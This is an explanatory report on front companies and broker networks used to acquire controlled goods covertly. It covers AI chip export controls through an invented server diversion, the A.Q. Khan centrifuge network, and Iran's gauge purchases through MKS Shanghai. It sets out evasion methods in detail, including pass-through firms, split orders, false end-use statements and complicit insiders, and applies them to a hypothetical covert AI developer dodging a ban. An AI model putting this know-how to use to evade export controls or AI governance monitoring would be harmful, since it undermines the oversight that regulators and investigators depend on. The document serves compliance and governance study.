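# Front companies and intermediary networks for acquiring computing power, data and talent covertly

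## How front companies hide a buyer

A front company trades under its own name to hide the party it buys for. Governments, armed forces and private firms have used front companies for decades, either to buy from sellers who would have refused them or to keep a purchase from being noticed. The metallurgist A.Q. Khan bought parts for Pakistan's nuclear programme this way in the 1970s. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, buyers in China turned to similar methods. In The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, a person familiar with the trade describes goods moving through several countries and front companies, with doctored export papers and false labels.

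A shell company is registered but has little or no staff, premises or business of its own. Many fronts are shells, but a front can also have employees and a warehouse. The paperwork lists a pass-through company as the final customer, but the company sends the goods on. It often has real operations, which make it harder to spot than a shell because a visitor would find a working business at the address.

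### An invented order

Suppose a research institute wants to buy 64 servers, each holding eight AI accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need), for about $20 million in total. American law requires a licence for the sale, and the institute expects to be refused. The institute is the hidden buyer, the party that pays for the goods and ultimately uses them. It goes to a broker, a person or firm that matches hidden buyers with sellers for a fee.

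The broker knows a hosting company in a third country, here called Harbour Data. It has an office, a server hall and a few dozen genuine customers, and it agrees to act as a pass-through for a commission. Harbour orders the servers in its own name and signs a statement that it will run them in its own hall. The money comes from Meridian Trading, a front company that the broker controls and that has only a bank account and a rented address. The seller hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport and customs paperwork for others, to fly the servers to Harbour. A week later, a second forwarder collects the crates and flies them to the institute.

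That second flight is diversion, which means sending goods to a user or place other than the one declared. Routing the goods through Harbour's country is transshipment, which is ordinary and lawful by itself.

| Party | What it knows | Papers it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Institute (hidden buyer) | What the servers are for; perhaps not who sold them | Its agreement with the broker, its payment to Meridian |
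| Broker | Both ends of the deal | Most of the file, though few pages carry its name |
| Meridian (front and payer) | Where the money came from and where it went | Bank transfers, a contract with Harbour |
| Harbour (pass-through) | That the servers will leave; possibly not for whom | Purchase order, end-use statement, seller's invoice, papers for both flights |
| Seller | That a hosting company wants servers | Purchase order, end-use statement, invoice, export filing, papers for the first flight |
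| First forwarder | The route as far as Harbour | Invoice, export filing, first air waybill |
| Second forwarder | The route from Harbour onward | Second air waybill, and whatever invoice Harbour supplies |

The institute's name appears nowhere in the seller's file. To find it, an investigator has to compare documents from different parties, such as the first and second air waybills (documents that travel with air freight and list its contents and the parties), or Harbour's purchase order and the records of the account that funded it. Real networks are messier than this example, because one person may play several roles, and people at a forwarder or even a pass-through company may believe the cover story.

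US export law defines some of these parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs and enforces US controls on dual-use exports (civilian goods with military uses), defines the purchaser as the person abroad who enters into the transaction, and an intermediate consignee as an agent who helps to deliver the goods. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the party that will use them. These can be different parties, since under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) the ultimate consignee "may be the end-user" but does not have to be. The export filing would correctly list Harbour as purchaser and ultimate consignee, and only the claim that it is also the end user would be false.

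### Why the buyer's identity matters

A licence is authorisation from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular export. Whether a seller needs one depends on the product, its destination, who will use it and for what. For advanced AI chips, it also depends on where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Since 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect, a seller has needed a licence to supply a server with these chips to a locally owned firm in Singapore, but not to supply the same server to a firm there with an American parent, provided the seller meets certain reporting requirements. The same applies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS singled out for their risk of diversion. Because ownership can determine whether a licence is needed, a company's incorporation papers can be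 valuable to a hidden buyer.

An export that requires a licence can be approved. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. A buyer may still prefer to stay hidden if it expects to fail that review or does not want to go through it.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of parties that sellers may not send controlled goods to without a licence. A listed company can try to avoid this restriction by registering a new company. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the controls to certain affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a parent's listing does not automatically cover a separately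 registered subsidiary, but a seller who knows that the listed parent will get the goods still needs a licence.

Sellers and regulators learn about end users largely from buyers. An end-user certificate is a signed statement telling the seller who will use the goods, where and for what. The eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the formal American version only for some licence applications, such as those for certain major defence equipment bound for countries other than China. In other sales, a less formal end-use statement may serve the same purpose. In either case, the signer is the buyer, who has the most reason to lie. The statement's value is partly legal, because signing a false one is a separate offence and leaves written evidence.

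### Red flags and liability

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller looks into who a customer is, who owns it and whether its order makes sense. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it, unless a specific rule requires more or the transaction raises a red flag, meaning an abnormal circumstance that suggests a forbidden user, use or destination. If there is a red flag, the exporter must investigate, and if doubts remain, it must drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

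BIS's list of red flags had 29 entries at the start of 2026. Some are decades old and close to common sense, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, or a freight forwarder given as the final destination. Newer ones fit the AI trade better. One covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and BIS mentions advanced computing products as a case where a seller would typically know who that is. Another covers new customers that share senior managers with a company on the Entity List. BIS added chip-specific advice in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

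Sellers also cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real end use. Such a policy usually counts against the firm when BIS sets a penalty.

The civil clause in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* names no state of mind, so a company that ships a controlled chip straight to a listed party without a licence can be fined for an honest mistake. Knowledge is an element of particular violations. The most important of these in a network is buying, selling, financing, forwarding or transporting goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Lawyers often sum up the two levels of liability as "knowledge" for civil cases and "willfully" for criminal ones, which is accurate for a seller whose goods somebody else diverts but not for every case.

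Knowledge in this sense does not require certainty. BIS's definition includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists, a phrase that has been in the export rules since 1996. A post on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, summarizes the standard as "What did you really think was happening?" An investigator can infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts.

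Criminal liability also requires prosecutors to show that the person acted willfully, which in American criminal law generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. According to BIS's *Penalties* page, the maximum civil penalty as of January 2025 is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting.

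Suppose that, in the invented order, the seller's engineer notices that Harbour's hall has only enough electricity for ten of the servers, but the sales manager ships all 64 without asking why. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so the company might face a civil penalty of up to $40 million. A criminal case against the manager would depend on what the manager understood about the law, which is much harder to prove. Harbour's director would have a weaker defence, having signed the false statement.

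The knowledge standard also applies to banks. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a bank may not finance a controlled export when it knows of a violation, and a bank that ignores red flags may count as knowing. In advice prompted by shipments to Russia, BIS recommended that banks screen their customers and, where appropriate, their customers' customers. Meridian's bank might be more likely than the seller to notice something odd, because it can see the money arrive from abroad shortly before the payment to Harbour.

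### How AI chips reach a customer

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors are large wholesalers, and there are only a few major ones, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely deal with the final customer and instead supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly smaller and spread across the world. In the longest chain, a chip is sold four times as it goes from designer to server maker to distributor to reseller to customer.

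Each seller in the chain usually vets only the next company in line. The liability rules encourage this because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have knowledge that the reseller intends to divert the chips. A foreign reseller that breaks the rules is itself liable, but American investigators may have trouble getting its records. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips* argues that tracking products to their final users would be prohibitively expensive and might drive away legitimate clients. Sellers also cannot see much of the evidence. BIS and the customs service can read the electronic filings that exporters make before shipment, but the government does not publish them.

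The stricter November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. This should expose some fronts, but an ownership check doesn't show where the customer sends the goods. A company like Harbour Data with local owners would pass the ownership part of the check and could still fly the goods on to another buyer.

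### Four things to buy, four kinds of trail

An AI project needs accelerators, cloud time, training data and skilled people. Accelerators are in principle the easiest of these to trace, because they are physical objects with serial numbers. They cross borders and leave behind invoices, waybills, customs filings and warehouse records. Forgers can fake these records, but the chips still have to be somewhere, and running them takes a building with a great deal of power.

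Cloud time is the rental of computing power in somebody else's data centre. Only data crosses a border, so the evidence consists of contracts, bills, account details and the provider's usage logs. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could often rent abroad the chips it could not import, and BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to close that route. The rule applies when a seller knows that its chips will serve, above a certain threshold, companies that are headquartered or have an ultimate parent in China or another covered country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation). That is roughly 760 H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia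 H100 chips, based on 8-bit operations per second. The threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so a buyer cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large rental among linked sites. A buyer who splits it among unconnected providers under different names may avoid the rule, depending on what each provider knows about its customer.

Training data is harder to trace than hardware. A buyer can license text from a vendor, collect it from the web, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. With distillation, the stronger model's developer holds the useful records: account registrations, payment cards, network addresses and the pattern of the questions. The copied outputs have no serial number and don't pass through customs.

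Hiring people creates records such as employment contracts, salary payments, visas, job advertisements and professional profiles. Employees can also grow suspicious and talk. Hiring through a front can hide the employer's name from outsiders and sometimes from the staff, but it is difficult to direct skilled researchers for long without telling them what they are building. Contracts and company policies restrict access to data and labour more often than export licensing does, so fewer sellers have a legal duty to ask who the real customer is.

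### A developer with something to hide

These purchases matter to AI governance because a ban on some kind of AI system would give new buyers a reason to hide. For example, a rule might allow AI tools, which do bounded tasks under human direction, but forbid autonomous general agents, which pursue open-ended goals across many fields with little supervision. A covert developer, which secretly builds a kind of AI system that a rule or agreement forbids, would need the same four things as everyone else, probably in quantities large enough to attract attention.

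Its position would differ from the institute's in one respect, because export controls depend largely on who the buyer is and where it is headquartered, while a ban on agents would depend on what the buyer makes. A company with a lawful tool business could buy a good deal under its own name and lie only about the purpose. It would need fronts for whatever its declared business could not explain, such as a second cluster of accelerators or a team of specialists in autonomous agents. Avellar and Grunewald expect that ways of checking chips and buyers under export controls could also help monitor future international agreements on AI. They warn that diverted computing power would make this harder, because it is hard to track or recover.

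## The A.Q. Khan nuclear supply network

In the invented order, Harbour lied to the seller only about who would use the goods. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network often also hid what the goods were. It had factories in several countries make parts for uranium centrifuges, and told at least one of them that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Khan and his suppliers first bought for Pakistan, and from the 1980s they also sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The sale to Libya is the best documented, because Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and gave international inspectors details of its purchases and payments.

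A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed inside a cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. One machine achieves very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them in groups called cascades. Building a plant therefore requires huge numbers of identical precision parts, and ordering them all from a single supplier would attract attention.

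### Khan in the Netherlands

Khan, a Pakistani, worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and a contractor to Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He got access to centrifuge technology there despite efforts to restrict it. The United States had pressed the Dutch to classify the technology in the 1960s, partly for fear that a foreigner would see the designs. According to *Part 1* (2021) of an online history of the affair, Urenco's founding treaty also required all three governments to agree before a non-national could have access.

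Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan. By Veerman's account, which a government review in Officiële Bekendmakingen repeats, Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman reported his suspicions and later lost his job. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article on the website of the SP, a Dutch political party, he recalls that the Dutch authorities detained and interrogated him for three days. He says people told him to burn his letters and keep quiet.

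It took more than 40 years for an official body to take his side. In July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found a link between his reports and his dismissal plausible, and found that his employer had given a false reason for dismissing him, according to a ministerial letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. The state's part is less clear. The national ombudsman investigated the security service in 1986 and found no improper conduct, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

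FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975, after he reportedly asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. He left for Pakistan that December. A Dutch government inquiry later said it could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secret data. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* treats this finding as an attempt to play the affair down. The inquiry's caution is hard to share, because the first centrifuge Khan's network later exported was a Dutch design.

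### From buying to selling

Pakistan began buying while Khan was still at FDO. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company in August 1975 for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. More purchases followed, many from Dutch companies that Khan knew through his job, which had also taught him what to ask for.

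Some of these early contacts stayed with him for decades. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer with expertise in vacuum technology, began working with Khan in the mid-1970s. Gotthard Lerch, a German, worked at the vacuum company Leybold Heraeus, which together with its sister firms supplied several secret weapons programmes before reforming in the early 1990s. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), the British supplier Peter Griffin explained his motive to British customs investigators by saying that the world was safer if everybody had a big stick than if only a couple of people did. Most of the others seem to have done it for the money.

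In his thesis on the network, which FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network* summarizes, Christopher Clary traces the later sales business to part of this purchasing operation. Khan already had designs, suppliers and routes, so each new customer cost him relatively little. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, add that exports gave Khan's collaborators more work. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) also lists pan-Islamism and hostility to Western nuclear controls among his motives.

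Iran became the network's first major customer in 1987. In 1994 or 1995, Khan asked B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir later told Malaysian investigators that an Iranian had brought two briefcases containing about $3 million in cash to the Dubai apartment where Khan used to stay. About 500 centrifuges went to Iran in the mid-1990s, enough to make roughly a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb in a year. Iran later ran purchasing networks of its own.

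According to Albright and Hinderstein, North Korea received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of potential suppliers, though it denied having a centrifuge programme. Khan also approached Iraq in 1990, after its invasion of Kuwait. Iraqi officials suspected a sting because Pakistan was an American ally, and they asked for a sample. They later told UN inspectors that they had never received anything.

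### An order for 10,000 centrifuges

The best account of the Libyan deal is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because the work looked too demanding. After a second round of talks, Libya received drawings and some parts in January 1991. After the UN imposed an embargo in 1992, much of what Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

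Libya contacted the network again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges, the older Pakistani model with an aluminium rotor, and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P2 machines, which have a stronger steel rotor, spin faster and enrich more uranium. Libya then ordered 5,000 P2s and later doubled the order to 10,000. It also ordered the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems to run them. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002.

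Other figures exist. Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010) summarizes a talk in which Albright spoke of a plant with 6,000 centrifuges. The IAEA's figure deserves more weight because the agency compared Libya's statements with the equipment, payment and shipping documents, and interviews with network members.

How much Libya paid the network is less certain. Senior American officials said in March 2004 that the network had received $100 million from Libya, according to OODA Loop (2004), a security news digest. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* gives the same sum, but for a deal in 1997. Muammar Qadhafi's son Saif put Libya's spending on its whole nuclear programme at only about $40 million, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Facilities*. The IAEA obtained details of the payments, but its report gives no total.

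For this money, Libya was to get a complete plant that could produce enough uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. The network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. In late 2001 or early 2002, it delivered documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

### The factory in Malaysia

Tahir organized the production. He had taken over his family's Dubai company, SMB Group, in 1985 and met Khan after winning contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. President George W. Bush later called one of Tahir's firms, SMB Computers, a front for the network (Wisconsin Project, *Nukes ‘R’ Us*). In 2001 Tahir considered making centrifuge parts in Turkey but chose Malaysia, where he had married in 1998 and was a permanent resident. His choice fits Salisbury's (2018) argument in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation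 networks* that personal connections and a country's level of development often matter as much as weak regulation.

The factory was Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, in Shah Alam. It had about 30 permanent staff and belonged to a petroleum services group. Most public information about its work comes from a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Tahir offered SCOPE a one-off order worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million at the time) and presented it as parts for the oil and gas business. He also sent Friedrich Tinner's son Urs as a technical consultant, who chose and installed machine tools and supervised production.

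Urs Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished and erased the drawings from SCOPE's computers. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

SCOPE made 14 types of stationary parts, such as casings and flanges, and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE supplied 15 percent of the components meant for Libya. A P2 centrifuge has about 100 different components, so 10,000 centrifuges needed around a million parts. The network spread the work over roughly half a dozen main workshops.

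| Participant | Part in the Libyan order | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir, Dubai | Organized production, paid suppliers, shipped goods onward | The customer and the purpose |
| Urs Tinner, consultant at SCOPE | Ran production in Malaysia | The purpose, as he admitted in a Swiss court in 2012 |
| SCOPE, Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts | Thought the parts were for oil and gas, according to the police |
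| Bikar Metal Asia, Singapore | About 300 tonnes of aluminium for SCOPE | Unclear; its head at the time never faced prosecution |
| Workshops in Turkey | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets | Unclear; a criminal case was still open in 2012 |
| Tradefin, South Africa | Equipment to feed gas into the plant and withdraw it | Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted knowing that it was for an enrichment plant |

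### Why splitting the machine worked

When Malaysian police showed photographs of the parts to the country's atomic licensing board, its experts replied that the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could identify the machine without seeing much more of it. The later seizure of SCOPE's parts included 2,208 casings and 2,208 of each of two other components. The equal numbers suggest that the parts belonged to one kind of machine, but they are equally consistent with an order for 2,208 industrial pumps.

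Making a single part could also involve several countries. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), from Albright's institute, ISIS, traces one such part, the motor housing. SCOPE's predecessor company bought the aluminium through Singapore and had it delivered to a Swiss firm for machining. The finished housings went to Turkey, where other members of the network put in the motors. Other aluminium went from a Russian producer through a Swiss broker to Singapore and then to SCOPE. None of these firms needed to know that the parts were for Libya to do its work.

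Export rules had gaps that matched this division of labour. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, and its atomic energy law did not cover SCOPE's parts. South Africa and Turkey did belong, so companies there could import from other member states with almost no checks on how they would use the goods.

How much the suppliers understood is less clear. The Malaysian police believed that some European suppliers, who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, knew what the parts might be for, while others thought they were oil-drilling or water-treatment equipment. At the Carnegie event, Albright said that most contributing companies had not known. But he and Hinderstein point out that many had little reason to check the stories they were told, because they risked neither punishment nor a guilty conscience.

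The police conclusion that SCOPE's managers were unaware also calls for some caution. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reported that the prime minister's son controlled the company, although the prime minister promised an investigation "without fear or favour". The police also described the aluminium as uncontrolled, but one of the invoices that ISIS obtained, addressed to Urs Tinner at SCOPE, includes high-strength tubes for P1 rotors, whose material is on international control lists and usually requires a licence. A different Malaysian company made those rotors. The invoice weakens the claim that nothing in the purchases could have raised concern, but it does not prove that SCOPE's managers knew about a centrifuge.

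Splitting the order worked much less well for the rotor, which has to survive extreme speeds and resembles few other products. Tradefin tried and failed to make P2 rotors from the special steel they require. Libya never received any rotating parts for its P2s, so after years of deliveries it did not have one complete machine from the order. The network had also sold Libya a machine shop with equipment from Spain and Italy, so Libya might have tried to make the missing parts itself.

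### The route through Dubai

Finished parts typically went to Dubai under false end-user certificates. Tahir's people repackaged them there and sent them on to Libya. Dubai's free trade zone put few controls on goods in transit. Most of the equipment that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of it more than once.

SCOPE's records ended with the pass-through country, like the seller's file in the invented order. The consignee for the four shipments was Aryash Trading Company in Dubai. For one consignment in August 2002, the delivery note named Gulf Technical Industries, but SCOPE sent the goods to a third company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, on Urs Tinner's instructions. Police found no document at SCOPE that mentioned Libya, and only Tahir and Tinner are said to have known about the second leg.

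A government can sometimes avoid such hubs by using its embassies and its own aircraft. Khan's private sales depended far more on commercial shipping and on a port where his associates already had companies. Lieggi (2013), in *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making*, doubts that a network's routes reveal much about its access to state resources. She points out that diplomatic bags cannot hold large equipment and that North Korea has used ordinary freight because it was more efficient. Her objection partly applies to Khan's network, since a million machine parts would have needed freight whoever sold them.

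### How the network came apart

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Accounts differ on the Tinner family's role. AFP's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs* relays a newspaper report that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later brought in his father and his brother Marco. According to the same report, the family helped sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran.

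The court record points to a later start. In *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz describe Friedrich Tinner's testimony that he made the first contact himself. The formal $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, dates from 18 June 2003. ISIS's documents also show that SCOPE complained about poor-quality aluminium tubes in March 2002, at Urs Tinner's request. A saboteur would have had less reason to complain, though an informant might have done so to avoid suspicion. In *A Note on Eli Lake’s New Report*, ISIS accepts that the family gave important help but says that its role has often been exaggerated, frequently with the family's encouragement.

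In autumn 2003 American and British agents learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, would carry centrifuge parts from the Gulf to Libya. Satellites had followed the cargo to Dubai, where somebody relabelled it "used machinery", according to a press account summarized by OODA Loop. German officials contacted the owner, and a US Navy ship escorted the vessel to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. On 4 October officials searched the BBC China at Taranto in Italy and removed five containers. The wooden boxes inside had SCOPE's logo on them.

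IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association that another container of P2 parts on the same ship escaped seizure. Libya later handed over the Turkish-made parts that had got through. Tahir said he sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that it arrived without trouble.

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programme. Its disclosures let inspectors trace the delivered equipment back to its suppliers, and the IAEA eventually identified suppliers and intermediaries in 13 countries. Libya's first account left out all contact with Khan before 1995, which the IAEA discovered only in 2007 from members of the network. In South Africa, police raided a factory in September 2004 and found a two-storey steel system for Libya's plant, packed in 11 freight containers. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear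 Network* describes this branch as previously undetected.

MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, attributes the network's exposure largely to years of American and British intelligence work. Suppliers' checks seem to have contributed very little. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key members of the network, but few people went to prison for long. Lerch was sentenced to five and a half years and served two. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under an internal security law and never charged him.

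The three Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 to knowingly helping Libya's weapons effort, and none of them served further prison time. Their case nearly collapsed because the Swiss government, under American pressure, had secretly ordered about 900,000 computer files destroyed. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from surviving copies.

### Whether Pakistan's government knew

Pakistani authorities arrested Khan at the end of January 2004. He confessed to selling technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and said that he had acted alone. The government pardoned him and put him under house arrest. He later claimed instead that he had followed government orders. Albright and Rietz give that claim little credibility. They believe he acted outside government authority with Libya and Iran, and went beyond what the government had allowed with North Korea.

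Other evidence suggests that Khan was not a lone criminal. Centrifuges from Pakistan's own weapons programme went to Iran, and Tahir recalled Khan telling him that centrifuges and uranium had been flown from Pakistan to Libya. The IAEA traced the uranium's route but could not confirm its origin. Albright and Hinderstein write that successive governments denied any involvement by Pakistani scientists and obstructed investigations for almost two decades.

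According to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the International Institute for Strategic Studies concluded in its 2007 dossier on nuclear black markets that Khan acted sometimes with state authority and sometimes independently, and that the Pakistani government "should have known" what he was doing. The reviewer suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask, so that they could deny knowledge if Washington confronted them.

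This last explanation fits the record best, because it accounts for the denials and the lack of curiosity without assuming that the government ordered each sale. But it is hard to test. Pakistan let foreign investigators send Khan written questions but not interview him, and he died in October 2021, as The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) reported.

### Whether waiting was wise

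According to the Carnegie chronology, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so that they could keep monitoring him. The argument for waiting is that an early arrest removes only one person and warns the rest of the network. Albright and Hinderstein, for example, report suspicions that members of the network destroyed evidence after news of the BBC China seizure came out too soon.

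Judged by their results, the early decisions are hard to defend. Khan went on to supply Pakistan's bomb programme and then foreign customers, and the United States often put other priorities ahead of stopping him. Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. But RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* calls the value of Khan's help to his customers "hotly debated", partly because expertise is much harder to transfer than equipment.

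Waiting from 2000 to 2003 is easier to defend. It led to the seizure and to informants inside the network, and a CIA spokesman called the network's disruption a "very significant intelligence success". Libya left much of its equipment in packing crates and never enriched any uranium. But the agencies could not have counted on that, since Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya might have finished assembling its plant in four or five years if it had continued.

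Libya also received its weapon documents during those years. It gave them up, but the IAEA found that members of the network held a substantial amount of similar material, and that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic and easy to copy. The Tinners also had weapon designs and, according to ISIS (2008), apparently did not tell the CIA about them.

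## Iran's purchases through front companies

Iran got its first centrifuges from Khan's network, but an enrichment plant needs new parts for as long as it runs. These include pressure transducers, gauges that monitor the near-vacuum inside the centrifuges and their pipes. They have to measure very low pressures accurately and withstand highly corrosive uranium hexafluoride. According to The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016), fewer than ten firms in the world make suitable ones. SCOPE's aluminium casings could pass for oil equipment, but a large order for these gauges suggests enrichment, so Iran's buyers had to hide who the gauges were for.

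Between 2009 and 2011, brokers buying for Iran obtained 1,185 gauges from MKS Instruments, a manufacturer in Andover, Massachusetts. American law required a licence to send the gauges to China and prohibited sending them to Iran. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account, drawing on court exhibits that include emails and more than 60,000 lines of chat between two of the brokers. Albright was also an expert witness for the prosecution, so the quotations deserve more trust than the judgements about how much harm the sales did.

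### An inquiry for 790 gauges

The hidden buyer was Kalaye Electric, the company that built Iran's centrifuge plants. The UN sanctioned it in 2006, and the United States did so in 2007. Kalaye bought through Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran manufacturer that also made equipment for the oil and gas industry. Eyvaz often passed its orders to Nicaro Engineering, the trading company of an Iranian named Seyed Jamili. Since 2005 Jamili had been buying industrial parts from Sihai Cheng, a broker in Shanghai who traded as Sohi Technology.

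In February 2009 Eyvaz asked Jamili for 790 gauges because it could no longer buy them directly in England. Its inquiry gave an MKS model number and mentioned a highly corrosive gas. Jamili passed the request to Cheng.

When Cheng first approached the MKS sales office in Shanghai, he said his customer was in Singapore but refused to give details, and the staff turned him away. By his own account, he then got the contact details of a local MKS agent, Wang Ping, from a friend at an electronics factory, but The Diplomat reports that the MKS staff themselves pointed him to Wang. Cheng described the events in a May 2009 email, which is good evidence, though he was also trying to impress a client with how hard he had worked.

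Wang also asked who the real end user was, and said the gauges must not go to the Middle East. Cheng promised that they were for Singapore and tempted him with the size of the order. The office and the agent were both right to ask about the end user, but neither reported the inquiry to Andover.

### Licences in other companies' names

Wang could get the gauges because several people at MKS Shanghai were already selling them illegally. Prosecutors said the scheme began in 2007 and was led by Qiang Hu, the office's sales manager. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) outlines the two kinds of deception it involved.

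One method used the licences of genuine customers. MKS typically got a licence to supply a customer with a fixed number of gauges, sometimes 200 or more, over two years. Hu's group ordered extra gauges under these licences and gave them to Wang. The other method used Wang's front company, Shanghai Racy System Integration. The group told Andover that Racy would use the gauges in medical cleaning equipment, and Andover applied for licences on that basis.

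The US Commerce Department therefore received applications from a reputable American manufacturer that believed they were accurate. The Shanghai group also kept two sets of books, so visiting auditors from Andover saw records that listed an authorised customer for every gauge.

| Party | Part in the order | Who it said the gauges were for |
|---|---|---|
| Jamili, for Eyvaz | Iranian broker | Kalaye, as he told Cheng |
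| Cheng | Chinese broker | A customer in Singapore |
| Wang and the MKS Shanghai group | Front company and insiders | Racy, or a regular MKS customer |
| MKS in Andover | Manufacturer and licence applicant | The same companies, in good faith |

Five companies acted as intermediaries between Kalaye and Andover: Eyvaz, Nicaro, Sohi, Racy and MKS's own subsidiary. The subsidiary mattered most because it was the part of MKS responsible for knowing the customer. Know-your-customer checks offer little protection when the people doing them are complicit in the deal, a problem that recurs with AI servers.

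Many of the group's other customers may have been fairly ordinary. Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) notes that the affidavit against Hu cited emails about Chinese firms that needed only a few gauges and found the licence process too cumbersome. With one doubtful exception, the affidavit included no claim that these firms would have been refused licences. If these customers were ordinary, Iran's order used a route that already existed partly to spare buyers the licence process.

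### Eleven shipments

The first four shipments, between April and August 2009, contained 185 gauges in lots of 30 to 61. Another 1,000 gauges left the United States in seven shipments between April 2010 and March 2011, including 300 in the last.

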